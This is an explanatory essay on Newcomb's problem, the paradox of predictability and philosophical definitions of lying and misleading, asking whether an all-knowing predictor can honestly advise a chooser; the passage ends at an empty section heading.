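# Can an omniscient predictor advise someone to pick one option without lying?

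## The predictor, the chooser and what counts as a lie

Decision theorists often test theories of rational choice with thought experiments about a being that knows in advance what a person will choose. In most of them, the being foresees the choice and sets a prize or penalty to match, but says nothing to the person. If it speaks before the person chooses, the person can react to its forecast or advice, and a forecast that would have come true if kept private may turn out false. Whether such a predictor can steer someone to the better of two options and stay honest is a question for decision theory, game theory and the philosophy of lying.

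Suppose a game show contestant is choosing between two boxes, an open one with $1,000 in it and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before she chooses, a predictor that has never been wrong tells her, "Take only the closed box." To give this advice honestly, the predictor presumably has to know what the closed box holds, what she would get from either choice, and what she will do after hearing the advice. It also must not tell her that the closed box is full if it is empty, or that she will take one box if she is going to take two. The advice doesn't explicitly make either claim, so it is unclear whether it could be a lie at all.

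### Newcomb's problem

The boxes come from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, a reliable predictor has already foreseen what the chooser will do. If it foresaw that she would take only the closed box ("one-boxing"), it put a million dollars inside. If it foresaw that she would take both ("two-boxing"), it left the closed box empty. She knows all this when she chooses.

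| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet only the people who take one box leave rich. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the predictor a superintelligence called Omega, a name that forum posts still use. Omega has been right on 100 observed occasions and flies off before the choice. The one-boxer taunts the two-boxer with "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer answers that Omega happens to reward irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about that.

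Evidential decision theory holds that a chooser should pick the act she would most welcome learning she had done. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, so a chooser who trusts the predictor treats her own one-boxing as a sign that the box is full, and she one-boxes. Causal decision theory holds that she should pick the act that would bring about the best results. On this view, she should take both boxes, because nothing she does now can fill or empty the box.

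Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever way she chooses. An evidential theorist values one-boxing at *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, so one-boxing has the higher value when *p* exceeds 0.5005. A causal theorist instead uses the probability *q* that the box is already full, which is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*.

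Even if the predictor cannot err, the two theories still disagree about whether "take only the closed box" can count as good advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an oversimplification to treat *p* = 1 as a plain choice between a million and a thousand, because the one-boxer, though certain to get her million, would still have done better by taking both boxes. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, likewise argues that it is irrational to let infallibility make a difference, and attributes the temptation to do so to a cognitive illusion.

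In the standard problem, nobody speaks to the chooser. If the predictor advises her, it must predict the choice she will make after hearing the advice. Suppose it tells two contestants to take only the opaque box. One follows the advice, and the other takes both boxes whatever anyone tells her. The first contestant's opaque box is full, and she leaves with $1,000,000. The second's is empty, and she leaves with $1,000. If the second had followed the advice with her box still empty, she would have left with nothing.

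### What the predictor knows

"Omniscient" can cover several kinds of knowledge, and a being could have one without another.

The predictor may have foreknowledge in the ordinary sense: it knows what will happen, including what it will say. If it knew only this, it might know that the contestant will take both boxes and get $1,000, and that it will say nothing to her. But it could not tell whether speaking to her would have helped.

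An omniscient predictor may also know what would happen under each option, including the options nobody takes. These counterfactuals have a less secure status than plain facts about the future. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account, "if she took both boxes, she would get $1,001,000" is true when she gets that sum in the nearest possible world where she takes both. This works well enough for boxes with fixed contents, but less well for a coin that nobody tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "if she tossed it, it would land heads" may be false or indeterminate, as may the same claim about tails. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, even an omniscient predictor can't know it. David Lewis avoided this difficulty by basing causal decision theory on "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things a person cares about do and do not depend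 causally on what she does now. A predictor that knows the true dependency hypothesis knows everything about the options that causal decision theory requires.

The predictor may also know how the chooser would react to each thing it might say. Her *reaction* is a function *r* that takes each possible message *m* and returns the option *r*(*m*) that she would pick after hearing it. Silence counts as a message, because the predictor can say nothing and she will still choose something. Suppose the contestant would take both boxes after silence, both boxes after "you will take both", and only the closed box after "take only the closed box". In the game with a talking predictor, she gets the million exactly when *r*(*m*) is "only the closed box". Only the third of these messages gets her the million, and a predictor that knew the payoffs perfectly but not her reaction could easily choose a different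 one.

Words can also change an outcome through other people. In *Lying and self-defeating prophecies*, Freitag (2024) describes a speaker called Prophet who is about to forecast whether the combination XYZ will win a lottery. In one version, Lottie can rig the lottery and wants revenge on Prophet. In another, Winnie can rig it and owes Prophet a favour. Prophet knows what each would do.

| What Prophet asserts | Draw if Lottie has the device | Draw if Winnie has the device |
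|---|---|---|
| "XYZ will win" | Some other numbers | XYZ |
| "XYZ will not win" | XYZ | Some other numbers |
| Nothing | Chance decides | Chance decides |

Prophet cannot make a false forecast when Winnie is in charge, but every forecast comes out false when Lottie is. A predictor's forecasts also come out false when it tells them to a contrarian chooser, who does the opposite of whatever anyone tells him he will do.

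Describing the chooser's reaction this way assumes that there is a fact about what they would do after each message. That assumption may fail if the chooser decides by tossing a coin. Newcomb seems to have noticed this problem. According to the wiki page *Newcomb's Problem*, he originally specified that the closed box would be empty for anyone who tried to decide by a coin flip.

### Predictions, conditionals and recommendations

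If the predictor speaks, it can say roughly three kinds of things. It can predict ("you will take only the closed box"), state a conditional ("if you take only the closed box, you will find a million dollars in it"), or recommend ("take only the closed box").

A prediction is true or false, but here, unusually, its truth depends on the effect of saying it. "You will take *a*", said aloud, is true exactly when *r*("you will take *a*") = *a*, that is, when the chooser takes *a* after hearing it. What she would have done if the predictor had said nothing doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

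Conditionals are also true or false, with the reservation about untossed coins, but the same words can make more than one claim. A material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. On that reading, a predictor could truthfully tell a committed one-boxer "if you take both boxes, the roof will fall in", because the one-boxer won't take both. But contestants will nearly always hear a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if they took both boxes, and that claim is false if the roof is sound.

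A predictor that phrases its recommendation as an order may not be asserting anything. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *Authentic Speech and Insincerity*, tests this with the order "go home now". The hearer cannot sensibly reply "that's true" or "that's false", so he concludes that the speaker has not asserted anything, at least not directly. On his account, an order aims to produce an intention in the hearer, while an assertion aims to produce a belief. He attributes a rival view to Magdalena Kaufmann, on which "go home now" expresses something like the proposition that you should go home now. If she is right, "take only the closed box" has a truth value, and the predictor has to consider whether it is true. The true/false test seems to favour Unnsteinsson for the bare imperative. But "you *should* take only the closed box" is a declarative sentence, so a predictor that says it can no longer use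 the test to show that it has asserted nothing.

### Lying, for a speaker that is never mistaken

Lying has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats one definition as traditional. It says that a person lies when they meet four conditions: they make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it is true.

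The traditional definition of lying does not require the statement to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade really is there, so by this definition Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. Conversely, a person who says something false in good faith has not lied. Some philosophers want to add falsehood as a further condition.

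This dispute doesn't matter for an omniscient speaker. Everything it believes is true, so it can never be in Ibbieta's position. It also can't make an honest mistake, as a human adviser might by sincerely but wrongly saying "You will take both." If the predictor asserts something false, it knows that it is false. Every false assertion it makes is therefore a lie, provided that it is a real assertion (a joke or a line in a play is not one) and, on the traditional view, that the predictor meant the hearer to believe it.

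To lie, a speaker must disbelieve what it says. Exactly when it must disbelieve it usually makes no difference, but the timing matters when saying the thing changes whether it is true. In Freitag's example, Prophet has a speech impediment and doubts she will get the words out. Lottie is at the device when Prophet tries to say "XYZ will not win". Because Prophet expects to fail, she expects no interference and thinks it very likely that XYZ will not win. Then the words come out, Lottie rigs the draw, and XYZ wins. By the standard definition, Prophet did not lie, because she did not disbelieve what she asserted. Freitag thinks this is plainly wrong, because she knew that the statement would be false if she managed to say it. He therefore defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false on condition that she makes it.

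*Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe* (Pruss 2012) gave the mirror image of this case earlier. An earthquake leaves a bilingual man deaf, and he wrongly thinks it has left him mute too. He tries to tell a rescue organiser "I can presently speak out loud in Polish", and succeeds. He believes the statement is false, but he knows it will be true if he manages to say it, and Pruss holds that he is sincere and does not lie. Don Fallis, whose earlier definition of lying was among those Pruss criticised, has since added a clause of this type, under which it is enough for the speaker to believe that the statement will be false if she succeeds in communicating it.

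An omniscient predictor will never be in one of these strange cases, since it always knows whether it will utter the words. Freitag's condition still matters while the predictor is deciding what to say, because saying a prediction can make a true one false or a false one true. To find out which predictions it can make without lying, the predictor has to test each one by supposing that it says it.

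Hugo Grotius held an older view, on which a well-meant falsehood need not be a lie. He argued that a lie, strictly speaking, violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that the hearer can tacitly consent to give up this right when the falsehood is to his advantage, as when someone comforts a sick friend with an untruth. The predictor could then tell the contestant almost anything that would make her rich without lying. Critics understandably find definitions of this sort morally lax, since the benevolent predictor avoids lying only because the word has been redefined.

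### Misleading and deceiving

Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that you know or believe is false, according to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as traditional. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* gives a similar rough account. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, so someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has lied but has only tried to deceive. Deceiving also doesn't require false words, or any words at all. A person can deceive by packing a suitcase to suggest a trip, asking a question, giving a command or staying silent.

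"Misleading" is a looser term, which some writers use for causing false beliefs even unintentionally. When philosophers contrast it with lying, they mean deliberately conveying something false by saying something literally true. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Jennifer Saul's standard example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was strictly true if the affair was over when he said it. Saul doubts that misleading is generally morally better than lying.

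Philosophers disagree about where the line between lying and misleading falls. Marsili (2023), in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, describes a traditional view, on which it depends on what the speaker said as opposed to implied, and a newer one, on which it depends on whether the speaker could consistently deny being committed to the claim. Andreas Stokke's test for the easy cases is whether the speaker could go on to reject the suggestion without contradicting themselves. If someone asks whether you are coming to a party and you answer "I have to work", they will conclude that you are not. But you could consistently have added "but I might go despite that", so the false suggestion was not part of what you said.

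The predictor has many ways to deceive a contestant without lying. Suppose it tells a contestant whose closed box is empty that everyone who has taken only the closed box has found a million dollars in it. The statement is true, but it invites her to think that her own box is full. If the predictor says it for that purpose and she comes to believe her box is full, it has deceived her.

On the traditional definition, silence can be a lie only if the parties have made it a signal. California courts, for example, treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. But silence can deceive without being a lie. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted even letting someone go on without a true belief as a form of deception. Others reply that this only leaves the person ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. That reply seems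 right at least for the predictor, since a being that knows everything will leave out nearly all of it whatever it says.

### Lies that deceive nobody

Critics of the traditional definition of lying have most heavily attacked its requirement that a liar intend to deceive. Thomas Carson gives two examples. In the first, a student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but also that the dean punishes only those who confess, so he tells the dean he did not cheat. In the second, a witness denies in court what everyone knows he saw, because he fears the defendant's friends. Neither expects anyone to believe him, but many people still want to call them liars.

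Those who agree that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive need another condition, or they will have to count actors and ironists as liars. Saul requires that the speaker take herself to be in a "warranting context", where saying something amounts to guaranteeing that it is true. For Stokke, a liar proposes to add a statement she disbelieves to the common ground, which is what all parties accept for the purposes of the conversation. Roy Sorensen defines lying as just asserting what one does not believe.

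Defenders of the intention requirement have answers. Jennifer Lackey argues that the student and the witness do mean to be deceptive, in the sense of concealing something. The reviewer of Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that even a bald-faced denial may create a little doubt about what everybody knows. No side has clearly won. Warranting accounts also have trouble, because it is hard to see how a speaker can guarantee something that everyone present knows is false.

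The traditional definition of lying leaves the predictor more ways to steer people without lying than Sorensen's does. Suppose a contestant distrusts the predictor, against all the evidence, and believes the opposite of whatever it tells her. Her closed box is full, and the predictor wants her to know this, so it tells her that the box is empty. This is not a lie under the traditional definition, because the predictor does not intend her to believe what it says, and the belief it does intend her to form is true. It is a lie under Sorensen's definition.

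### Insincere advice

Most philosophers who have considered the matter deny that a recommendation can be a lie. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, and commands and exhortations are not statements. Carson holds that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement. Stokke also limits lies to declarative sentences.

Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, shows that the verdict is harder to justify than it looks. "I promise that I will wear a blue dress" can be a lie, but "I advise that you try that quiche" cannot, though it can mislead by suggesting that the quiche is good. Yet both are declarative sentences with the same grammar, and each contains a clause that the speaker may think false and want the hearer to believe. Definitions based on the intention to deceive, as Marsili formulates them, therefore count some advice as lying. He considers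 this a fault in the definitions and proposes that a liar must commit herself to the truth of what she says, which someone who merely advises does not do. His objection applies to "I advise that you take only the closed box". It does not obviously apply to the bare imperative "Take only the closed box", which is not a declarative sentence.

The predictor may still be able to lie through what its advice presupposes. Marsili mentions an argument by Emanuel Viebahn that people can lie in this way. If they can, "take the million in the closed box" is a lie when the box is empty, while "take only the closed box" presupposes little more than that the box exists.

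Advice that cannot be a lie may still be insincere, though philosophers disagree about when. On the standard view, which comes from John Searle, a speaker who tells someone to do something is insincere if she does not want it done. Stokke generalises this view in the abstract of a 2017 talk for Stockholm University's *CLLAM Seminar*. He argues that a speaker who gives an order, asks a question or utters an exclamation proposes to make it common ground that she has a certain attitude, and that the utterance is insincere if she lacks it. Some philosophers hold that orders cannot be insincere. Unnsteinsson would call an order to somebody else fake or non-genuine if the speaker lacks the matching wish, and he keeps "insincere" for orders that people give themselves.

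By Searle's test, a predictor that says "take only the closed box" is sincere if it wants the contestant to do that. The test depends on the speaker's wishes, not the hearer's interests, so a predictor that wanted her to go home with as little as possible would also pass if it recommended the choice that led to that.

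## The case that no announced prediction is safe

The most direct approach is for the predictor to tell someone what she will choose. Most people would have no reason to defy the prediction, but a contrarian always will, so anything the predictor announces to her about her choice will be false, however much the predictor knows.

A machine can be a contrarian as easily as a person can. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Such a box would be easy to build. Pairing it with a perfect predictor produces what philosophers call the paradox of predictability:

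1. The laws of nature are deterministic. Together with the state of the world at one time, they fix everything that happens later.
2. A predictor knows the laws and the state of the world this morning, and it can calculate as much as it likes. It should therefore be able to work out which light the box will flash tonight.
3. Someone forces the predictor to reveal its prediction and feeds the prediction to the box.
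4. If the prediction is "red", the box flashes green. If it is "green", the box flashes red.
5. Either way the prediction is false, although the predictor had everything it seemed to need.

In terms of the reaction function, *r*("red") is green and *r*("green") is red, so announcing either prediction makes it false. More knowledge can't help the predictor, because both available predictions fail. A contestant who isn't naturally contrary could also make either prediction false by bringing the box to the studio, labeling its lights "one box" and "both boxes", and choosing whichever option it flashes.

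Giving odds instead of a flat prediction doesn't help much either. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a hypothetical machine that is 99% accurate about people who haven't seen its predictions, and a rebel called Bob who has seen them. Bob doesn't do something if the machine gives a probability of at least 50% that he will, and does it if the probability is lower, so any number the machine shows him is on the wrong side of 50%. An omniscient predictor that gave odds would also be pretending to a doubt it doesn't have.

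### Scriven's proof and its hidden premise

Much of this literature goes back to the philosopher Michael Scriven. It was already widely accepted that announcing a prediction can make it false. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) made the stronger claim that some choosers are unpredictable even to a predictor that tells them nothing, writing that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

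Scriven's chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, and doing something unpredicted must be worth more to her than the difference between her best option and her worst. A contestant choosing between a sure $1,000,000 and a sure $1,000 would have to value defiance at more than $999,000, so there are presumably fewer contrarians when the stakes are high. The chooser must also know all the information the predictor uses and have time to work out what follows from it.

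Suppose this information implies that she will pick option A. She can work that out too, so she picks something else, and the information must have contained a mistake. Accurate information therefore can't imply any particular choice, which leaves the predictor with no basis for a prediction. Scriven applies the proof only to predictors that work from information. It does not cover a prophet who simply sees the future, at least until the prophet announces the prediction.

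One objection is that Scriven has assumed what he needed to prove, because if we knew everything about a person, she would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds the odds are better than a thousand to one that he has defied at least one correct prediction. The argument is slightly odd because it assumes that an omniscient psychologist would have had a correct prediction to announce. But it does show that hearing a guess doesn't stop him from turning the other way.

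David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson published the best-known reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a year later. They accept that the chooser, whom they call the avoider, will falsify any prediction she hears. They also accept that the predictor can't escape by working out its answer and then reversing it, because she will defy its final prediction however many times it reverses itself.

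Lewis and Richardson reject the claim that the avoider can always work out a secret prediction. To finish its prediction, the predictor has to calculate what she will calculate, and she has to calculate what it will calculate, so the more work one does, the more the other has to do. Scriven's proof requires that both can have enough computing power to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it. In principle, either could have enough power to finish against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other. If only the predictor finishes, its secret prediction is true.

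Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider who can calculate without limit and puts off her choice until she has finished. If she can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both will calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't think endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply seems right, and it leaves an honest predictor some options. Scriven's argument requires secret predictions to fail as well as announced ones, and he did not show that they do.

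### Speaking from inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009) give a short argument about announced predictions in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let the chooser's act *A* and the prediction *P* each be either 0 or 1, and let the predictor print *P* at a fixed time before she acts. The predictor succeeds if *P* = *A*. A contrarian who sees the printout makes *A* = not-*P*, so the predictor has to solve *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. They argue that Lewis and Richardson's point about computing power is irrelevant here, because the chooser can respond to the printed prediction even if the predictor calculates infinitely fast.

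The future is still certain. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then the chooser will do 1, and anyone who understands the arrangement, including the predictor, can see this in advance. But if it printed 1, she would do 0, so the predictor knows what she will do but can't truthfully tell her.

A predictor forced to announce a prediction to a known contrarian must say something it knows will turn out false. This is a lie on Sorensen's definition if a forced prediction is a real assertion. It may not be a lie on the traditional definition, because the predictor may not intend the contrarian to believe it.

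Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by distinguishing an observer outside the universe from a predictor inside it. The laws fix both *P* and *A*. The outside observer's prediction, *P*\*, is not an event in the universe, so the observer can set it equal to *A*. The inside predictor's prediction is the event *P* itself, so it succeeds only if the laws make *P* match *A*. *P* and *A* always match if the chooser does whatever she hears she will do, and never match if she is a contrarian.

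A contrarian can't defeat the outside observer in the same way. She would have to make *A* = not-*P*\*, and since *P*\* = *A*, she would have to do something other than what she does. Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from the paradox, that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense". It is hard to see how the paradox alone could show this, because it arises only if the prediction reaches the chooser.

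Being outside the universe helps a predictor only while it says nothing. If a god tells a game show contestant which box she will take, its words are an event in the world, and she can react to them as she would to anything else she hears.

### Why can't the predictor just know enough?

Ismael denies that determinism implies that a powerful enough being inside the universe could predict everything. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if it is complete, because a body missing from the list could always exert an extra force. Someone inside the universe can keep adding to the list but can't observe that nothing is missing from it.

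She reaches the same conclusion from special relativity. Everything that can influence an event lies in its past light cone, the region from which light could have reached it. The box flashes after the predictor speaks, so the past light cone of the flash includes events that the predictor's does not. Some of what determines the flash therefore can't have reached the predictor when it makes its prediction.

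This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an omniscient computer, but it has little bearing on a predictor that we have assumed to be omniscient. Ismael also identifies a problem that complete information about the past would not remove, which is that a revealed prediction interferes with what it predicts. Suppose someone asks an oracle with a display screen, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "yes", it is wrong because the answer on the screen is not "no". If it displays "no", it is also wrong, because the answer on the screen is "no".

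In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst finds the appeal to missing information inadequate because the predictor could guess that its list is complete without knowing it. If the guess is right and the predictor calculates correctly, its prediction should be correct, yet the box will still make it false. Dorst also doubts that the information would be inaccessible in every possible universe. He imagines one like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on its neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could presumably inspect every cell.

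Dorst uses a story about a stone tablet to illustrate what is left unexplained. At the beginning of time, God writes down in plain English everything that will ever happen, and you find the tablet in your backyard. You read which light the box will flash, and someone feeds your prediction to the box. If the box works, you must have misread the tablet, however carefully you checked, and he thinks we should want to know why.

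Dorst's answer depends on what laws of nature are. On the view named after David Hume, laws summarize everything in the history of the universe but do not make any of it happen. The prediction and the flash are both part of that history. By going against the prediction, the box helps determine the correct summary, and so ensures that the predictor used a wrong one. He compares this to asking someone to name a tune by playing a note on the piano, when the note itself changes the tune.

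Dorst admits that the explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about what the box will do, so he has to combine the Humean view with a theory of time on which the future does not yet exist. Such theories are hard to reconcile with relativity. They also fit poorly with an omniscient predictor, because there would be no fact this morning about tonight's flash for it to know.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor inside the universe is possible. According to Dorst, they hold that it is logically impossible for the predictor and the box to meet, and that this needs no further explanation. Dorst concedes that we may not need an explanation, but thinks we should prefer to have one if we can find it.

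### An impossible instruction

Alexandros Syrakos, an engineer at the University of Cyprus, argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2023) that the paradox has no implications for determinism or free will. He imagines a row of falling dominoes with a heavy block near the end that fits into either of two slots. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to place the block to announce what the last domino will do, but the propping slot means "fall" and the other slot means "stand".

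No placement of the block gives a true prediction. Without the word "predict", the task is either to put the block where it props up the domino and have the domino fall, or to put it where it doesn't and have the domino stand. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible, or blame determinism for it. Syrakos makes the same point with a short computer program that asks the user to predict its output and then prints the opposite. Anyone who reads the code understands the program completely, but still can't type in a word that matches the output.

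Syrakos is persuasive about determinism, which holds in all of his examples. But his diagnosis doesn't help a predictor that has to be honest. He traces the problem to the convention that links a slot or button to its intended meaning, and speaking honestly requires respecting conventions of this kind. If the predictor says "you will take both boxes" and this makes the contestant take one, the predictor has still said something false, even though the meaning of English words is only a convention.

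### When both boxes are transparent

The same obstacle appears in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can see into both boxes. The predictor still decides whether to put $1,000,000 into Box B, the closed box in the original version. Suppose it tries to fill Box B if and only if the chooser will take only Box B. It now reveals its prediction to her without speaking, by filling the box or leaving it empty.

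Whether it can keep to the rule depends on how she reacts to what she sees.

| If Box B is full, she takes | If Box B is empty, she takes | Can the predictor fill Box B and keep its rule? | Can it leave Box B empty and keep its rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | Yes | No |
| Only B | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Both | No | Yes |
| Both | Only B | No | No |

The contrarian, in the last row, takes both boxes if she sees the million, so the predictor should have left Box B empty. If she sees that Box B is empty, she takes it alone, so the predictor should have filled it. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, points out that a chooser like this makes the general rule impossible to keep. When Box B is empty, she gives up the $1,000 in the other box and leaves with nothing.

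Arbital therefore uses a different rule. The predictor fills Box B if and only if it predicts that she would take Box B alone *when faced with a full Box B*. The contrarian would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves Box B empty. She then takes only Box B, which is consistent with the prediction because it was about her reaction to a full box. The predictor avoids the paradox by predicting that one reaction instead of her final choice.

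Causal decision theory recommends that someone who sees the million take both boxes, as it does when the box is closed, because her choice can't make the money disappear. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only Box B when the box is closed, but here it also recommends taking both, because she has already seen the money and taking one box would not be further good news. Arbital contrasts these theories with logical decision theory, which evaluates a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also examined, and which recommends taking only Box B. If the predictor is reliable, people who follow causal or evidential decision theory will rarely see a full box.

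Arbital assumes that the predictor might be wrong next time. If it could never be wrong, a person who saw the million and considered taking both boxes would be considering something that couldn't happen.

A transparent box may also reveal more than the predictor meant to tell the chooser. Arbital suggests that a chooser who has until the end of the day to decide could resolve to take only Box B if the stock market rises, and both boxes otherwise. If she sees that Box B is full, she can infer that the market will rise and buy call options before it does.

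### Silence and the sealed envelope

The paradox depends on the prediction reaching the chooser. As Dorst notes, a perfect predictor and a contrarian box can exist in the same universe if the predictor makes no prediction about the box, if the box never receives the prediction, or if the box malfunctions. A predictor that isn't forced to speak can keep its prediction private.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* compares the case of Bob with two other puzzles. In computer science, the halting problem shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so we conclude that a perfect predictor is impossible. In stories about time travel, we usually conclude that the rebel is impossible, and that the traveller can't kill his own grandfather. A less common answer is that the predictor and the rebel never communicate. This would look like an absurd coincidence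 if the machine broke down every time the researchers tried to show Bob a prediction. But it is no coincidence if the predictor can choose whether to speak, and doesn't give Bob a prediction because it foresees that any prediction it gives him will be false.

To show that it foresaw the contestant's choice, the predictor can write its prediction down, seal it in an envelope and let her open it after she has chosen. Seeing the envelope may affect her choice, but the predictor can allow for that. She can't deliberately defy the prediction unless she learns or works out what it is. The closed box in the original version of Newcomb's problem plays a similar role, since its contents depend on the prediction and she can't see them until she has chosen.

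Staying silent may not keep a prediction secret. Scriven describes an insurance agent who reads a driver's terrible record and refuses him collision cover. The agent hasn't stated a prediction, but the driver can tell what the agent expects and may drive more carefully as a result. Similarly, if a predictor stayed silent only when it expected a contestant to take both boxes, a contestant who knew this could infer the prediction from the silence.

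The predictor can also say something true that doesn't reveal which option she will pick. It can tell a contrarian, "Whatever I say you will do, you will do something else." If she has ten options, it may be able to rule one out and still be right, but if she has only two, ruling one out amounts to predicting the other.

People are rarely contrary about everything, so the predictor will not always need these precautions. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions that others reveal to us. A person might go along with a forecast that she will help her neighbour fix a shed, since she sees no reason not to, but defy it if she learned that the forecaster was using it to manipulate her. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether anything could stop someone from adopting a policy of defying every prediction she learns of, and expects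 most of us to say no. A predictor that tries to steer people by announcing what they will do therefore has to watch for those who resent being steered.

Silence and sealed envelopes give the chooser no guidance. Scriven concluded that God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to defy it, and that omniscience therefore puts some limit on God's benevolence. The predictor in Newcomb's problem faces a small version of this difficulty. Suppose a contrarian contestant would take both boxes and leave with $1,000 if the predictor said nothing. If the predictor tells her "you will take both boxes", she will take only the closed one, and the predictor, having foreseen this, will have put the million inside. So the predictor can get her the million by announcing a prediction only if that prediction is false.

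## The case that a true prediction can be found and can steer

A predictor that knows how someone will react can make only predictions that would still be true after she heard them. It could make no such prediction about her choice to a contrarian, who would do the opposite of whatever it predicted, but most people are not contrarians.

### The five-dollar puzzle

In a puzzle posted on an online forum, Omega is a perfect predictor that never lies. It walks up to you and says it has predicted that you will give it $5. Do you pay?

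The person who posed the puzzle thought the answer was obviously yes, because Omega would not have predicted that you would pay if you weren't going to. Others on the forum said they would tell Omega to get lost. One proposed hitting it with a sock full of 500 pennies, which would arguably have made the prediction true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that how you react to a prediction determines which predictions you will hear. If he told strangers that he was truthful, that he was good at predicting people, and that they were about to give him $5, they would give him nothing. He knows this, so he wouldn't make the prediction. If people did give him the money, he "might well go around making such predictions".

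Yudkowsky's answer makes both sides right. Anyone who hears an honest Omega make this prediction will pay, and people who would refuse will never hear it. Omega can predict your response to its own prediction without circularity, because it only has to check what you would do after hearing it.

Someone disposed to refuse loses nothing here, whereas an honest but greedy Omega could collect $5 from every compliant person it met. So a true prediction can steer people, though not always to their advantage. One commenter who would refuse if given the prediction alone said he would pay if Omega promised him $10 in return. Omega could then honestly predict that he would pay, as long as it also made the offer.

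### Which true predictions can steer

If there are only two options, A and B, a chooser can react to the two possible predictions in four ways.

| Chooser | Takes after "you will take A" | Takes after "you will take B" | True predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | A | A | One: "you will take A" |
| Always takes B | B | B | One: "you will take B" |
| Does as predicted | A | B | Two |
| Contrarian | B | A | None |

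Only the contrarian leaves the predictor with no true prediction, but a true prediction steers someone only if she acts differently after hearing it than she would have if the predictor had stayed silent. Suppose B is better for her and she would take A if nobody spoke. The predictor can honestly steer her to B with a prediction only if *r*("you will take B") = B. This is true of someone who does as predicted, but not of someone who always takes A. Someone who always takes B doesn't need steering.

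It can also steer a chooser who takes A after silence but B after any prediction. The table puts her in the same row as someone who always takes B, because it doesn't show what choosers do after silence.

Another forum commenter gave an example in which speaking would change the outcome. A predictor foresees that if it says nothing, you will drive as usual and have an accident in half an hour. If it tells you that you will have an accident, you will drive carefully and arrive safely. The predictor decides to say nothing, shuts itself in a metal box, and knows that you will crash.

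Suppose a kinder predictor wants to save you without lying. It can't say "you will crash", because hearing this would prevent the crash. It might say "you will drive carefully today and get home safely". If you wonder why an omniscient being brought up your driving, you may well drive carefully, and the prediction will be true. But if you find it reassuring and drive as usual, you will crash and the prediction will be false. The predictor knows which would happen. If you would crash, it needs another kind of statement, such as a conditional.

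In Newcomb's problem, a prediction reveals what is in the closed box. Suppose a contestant would take both boxes if the predictor said nothing, but will do whatever it says she will do. The predictor can fill the closed box and truthfully tell her "you will take only the closed box", and she wins $1,000,000. A more calculating contestant would infer from the same words that the million was already there and take both boxes, so the predictor can't honestly say them to her. It can honestly tell her that she will take both boxes, but she was going to do that anyway, and she gets $1,000.

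### Forecasting a crowd

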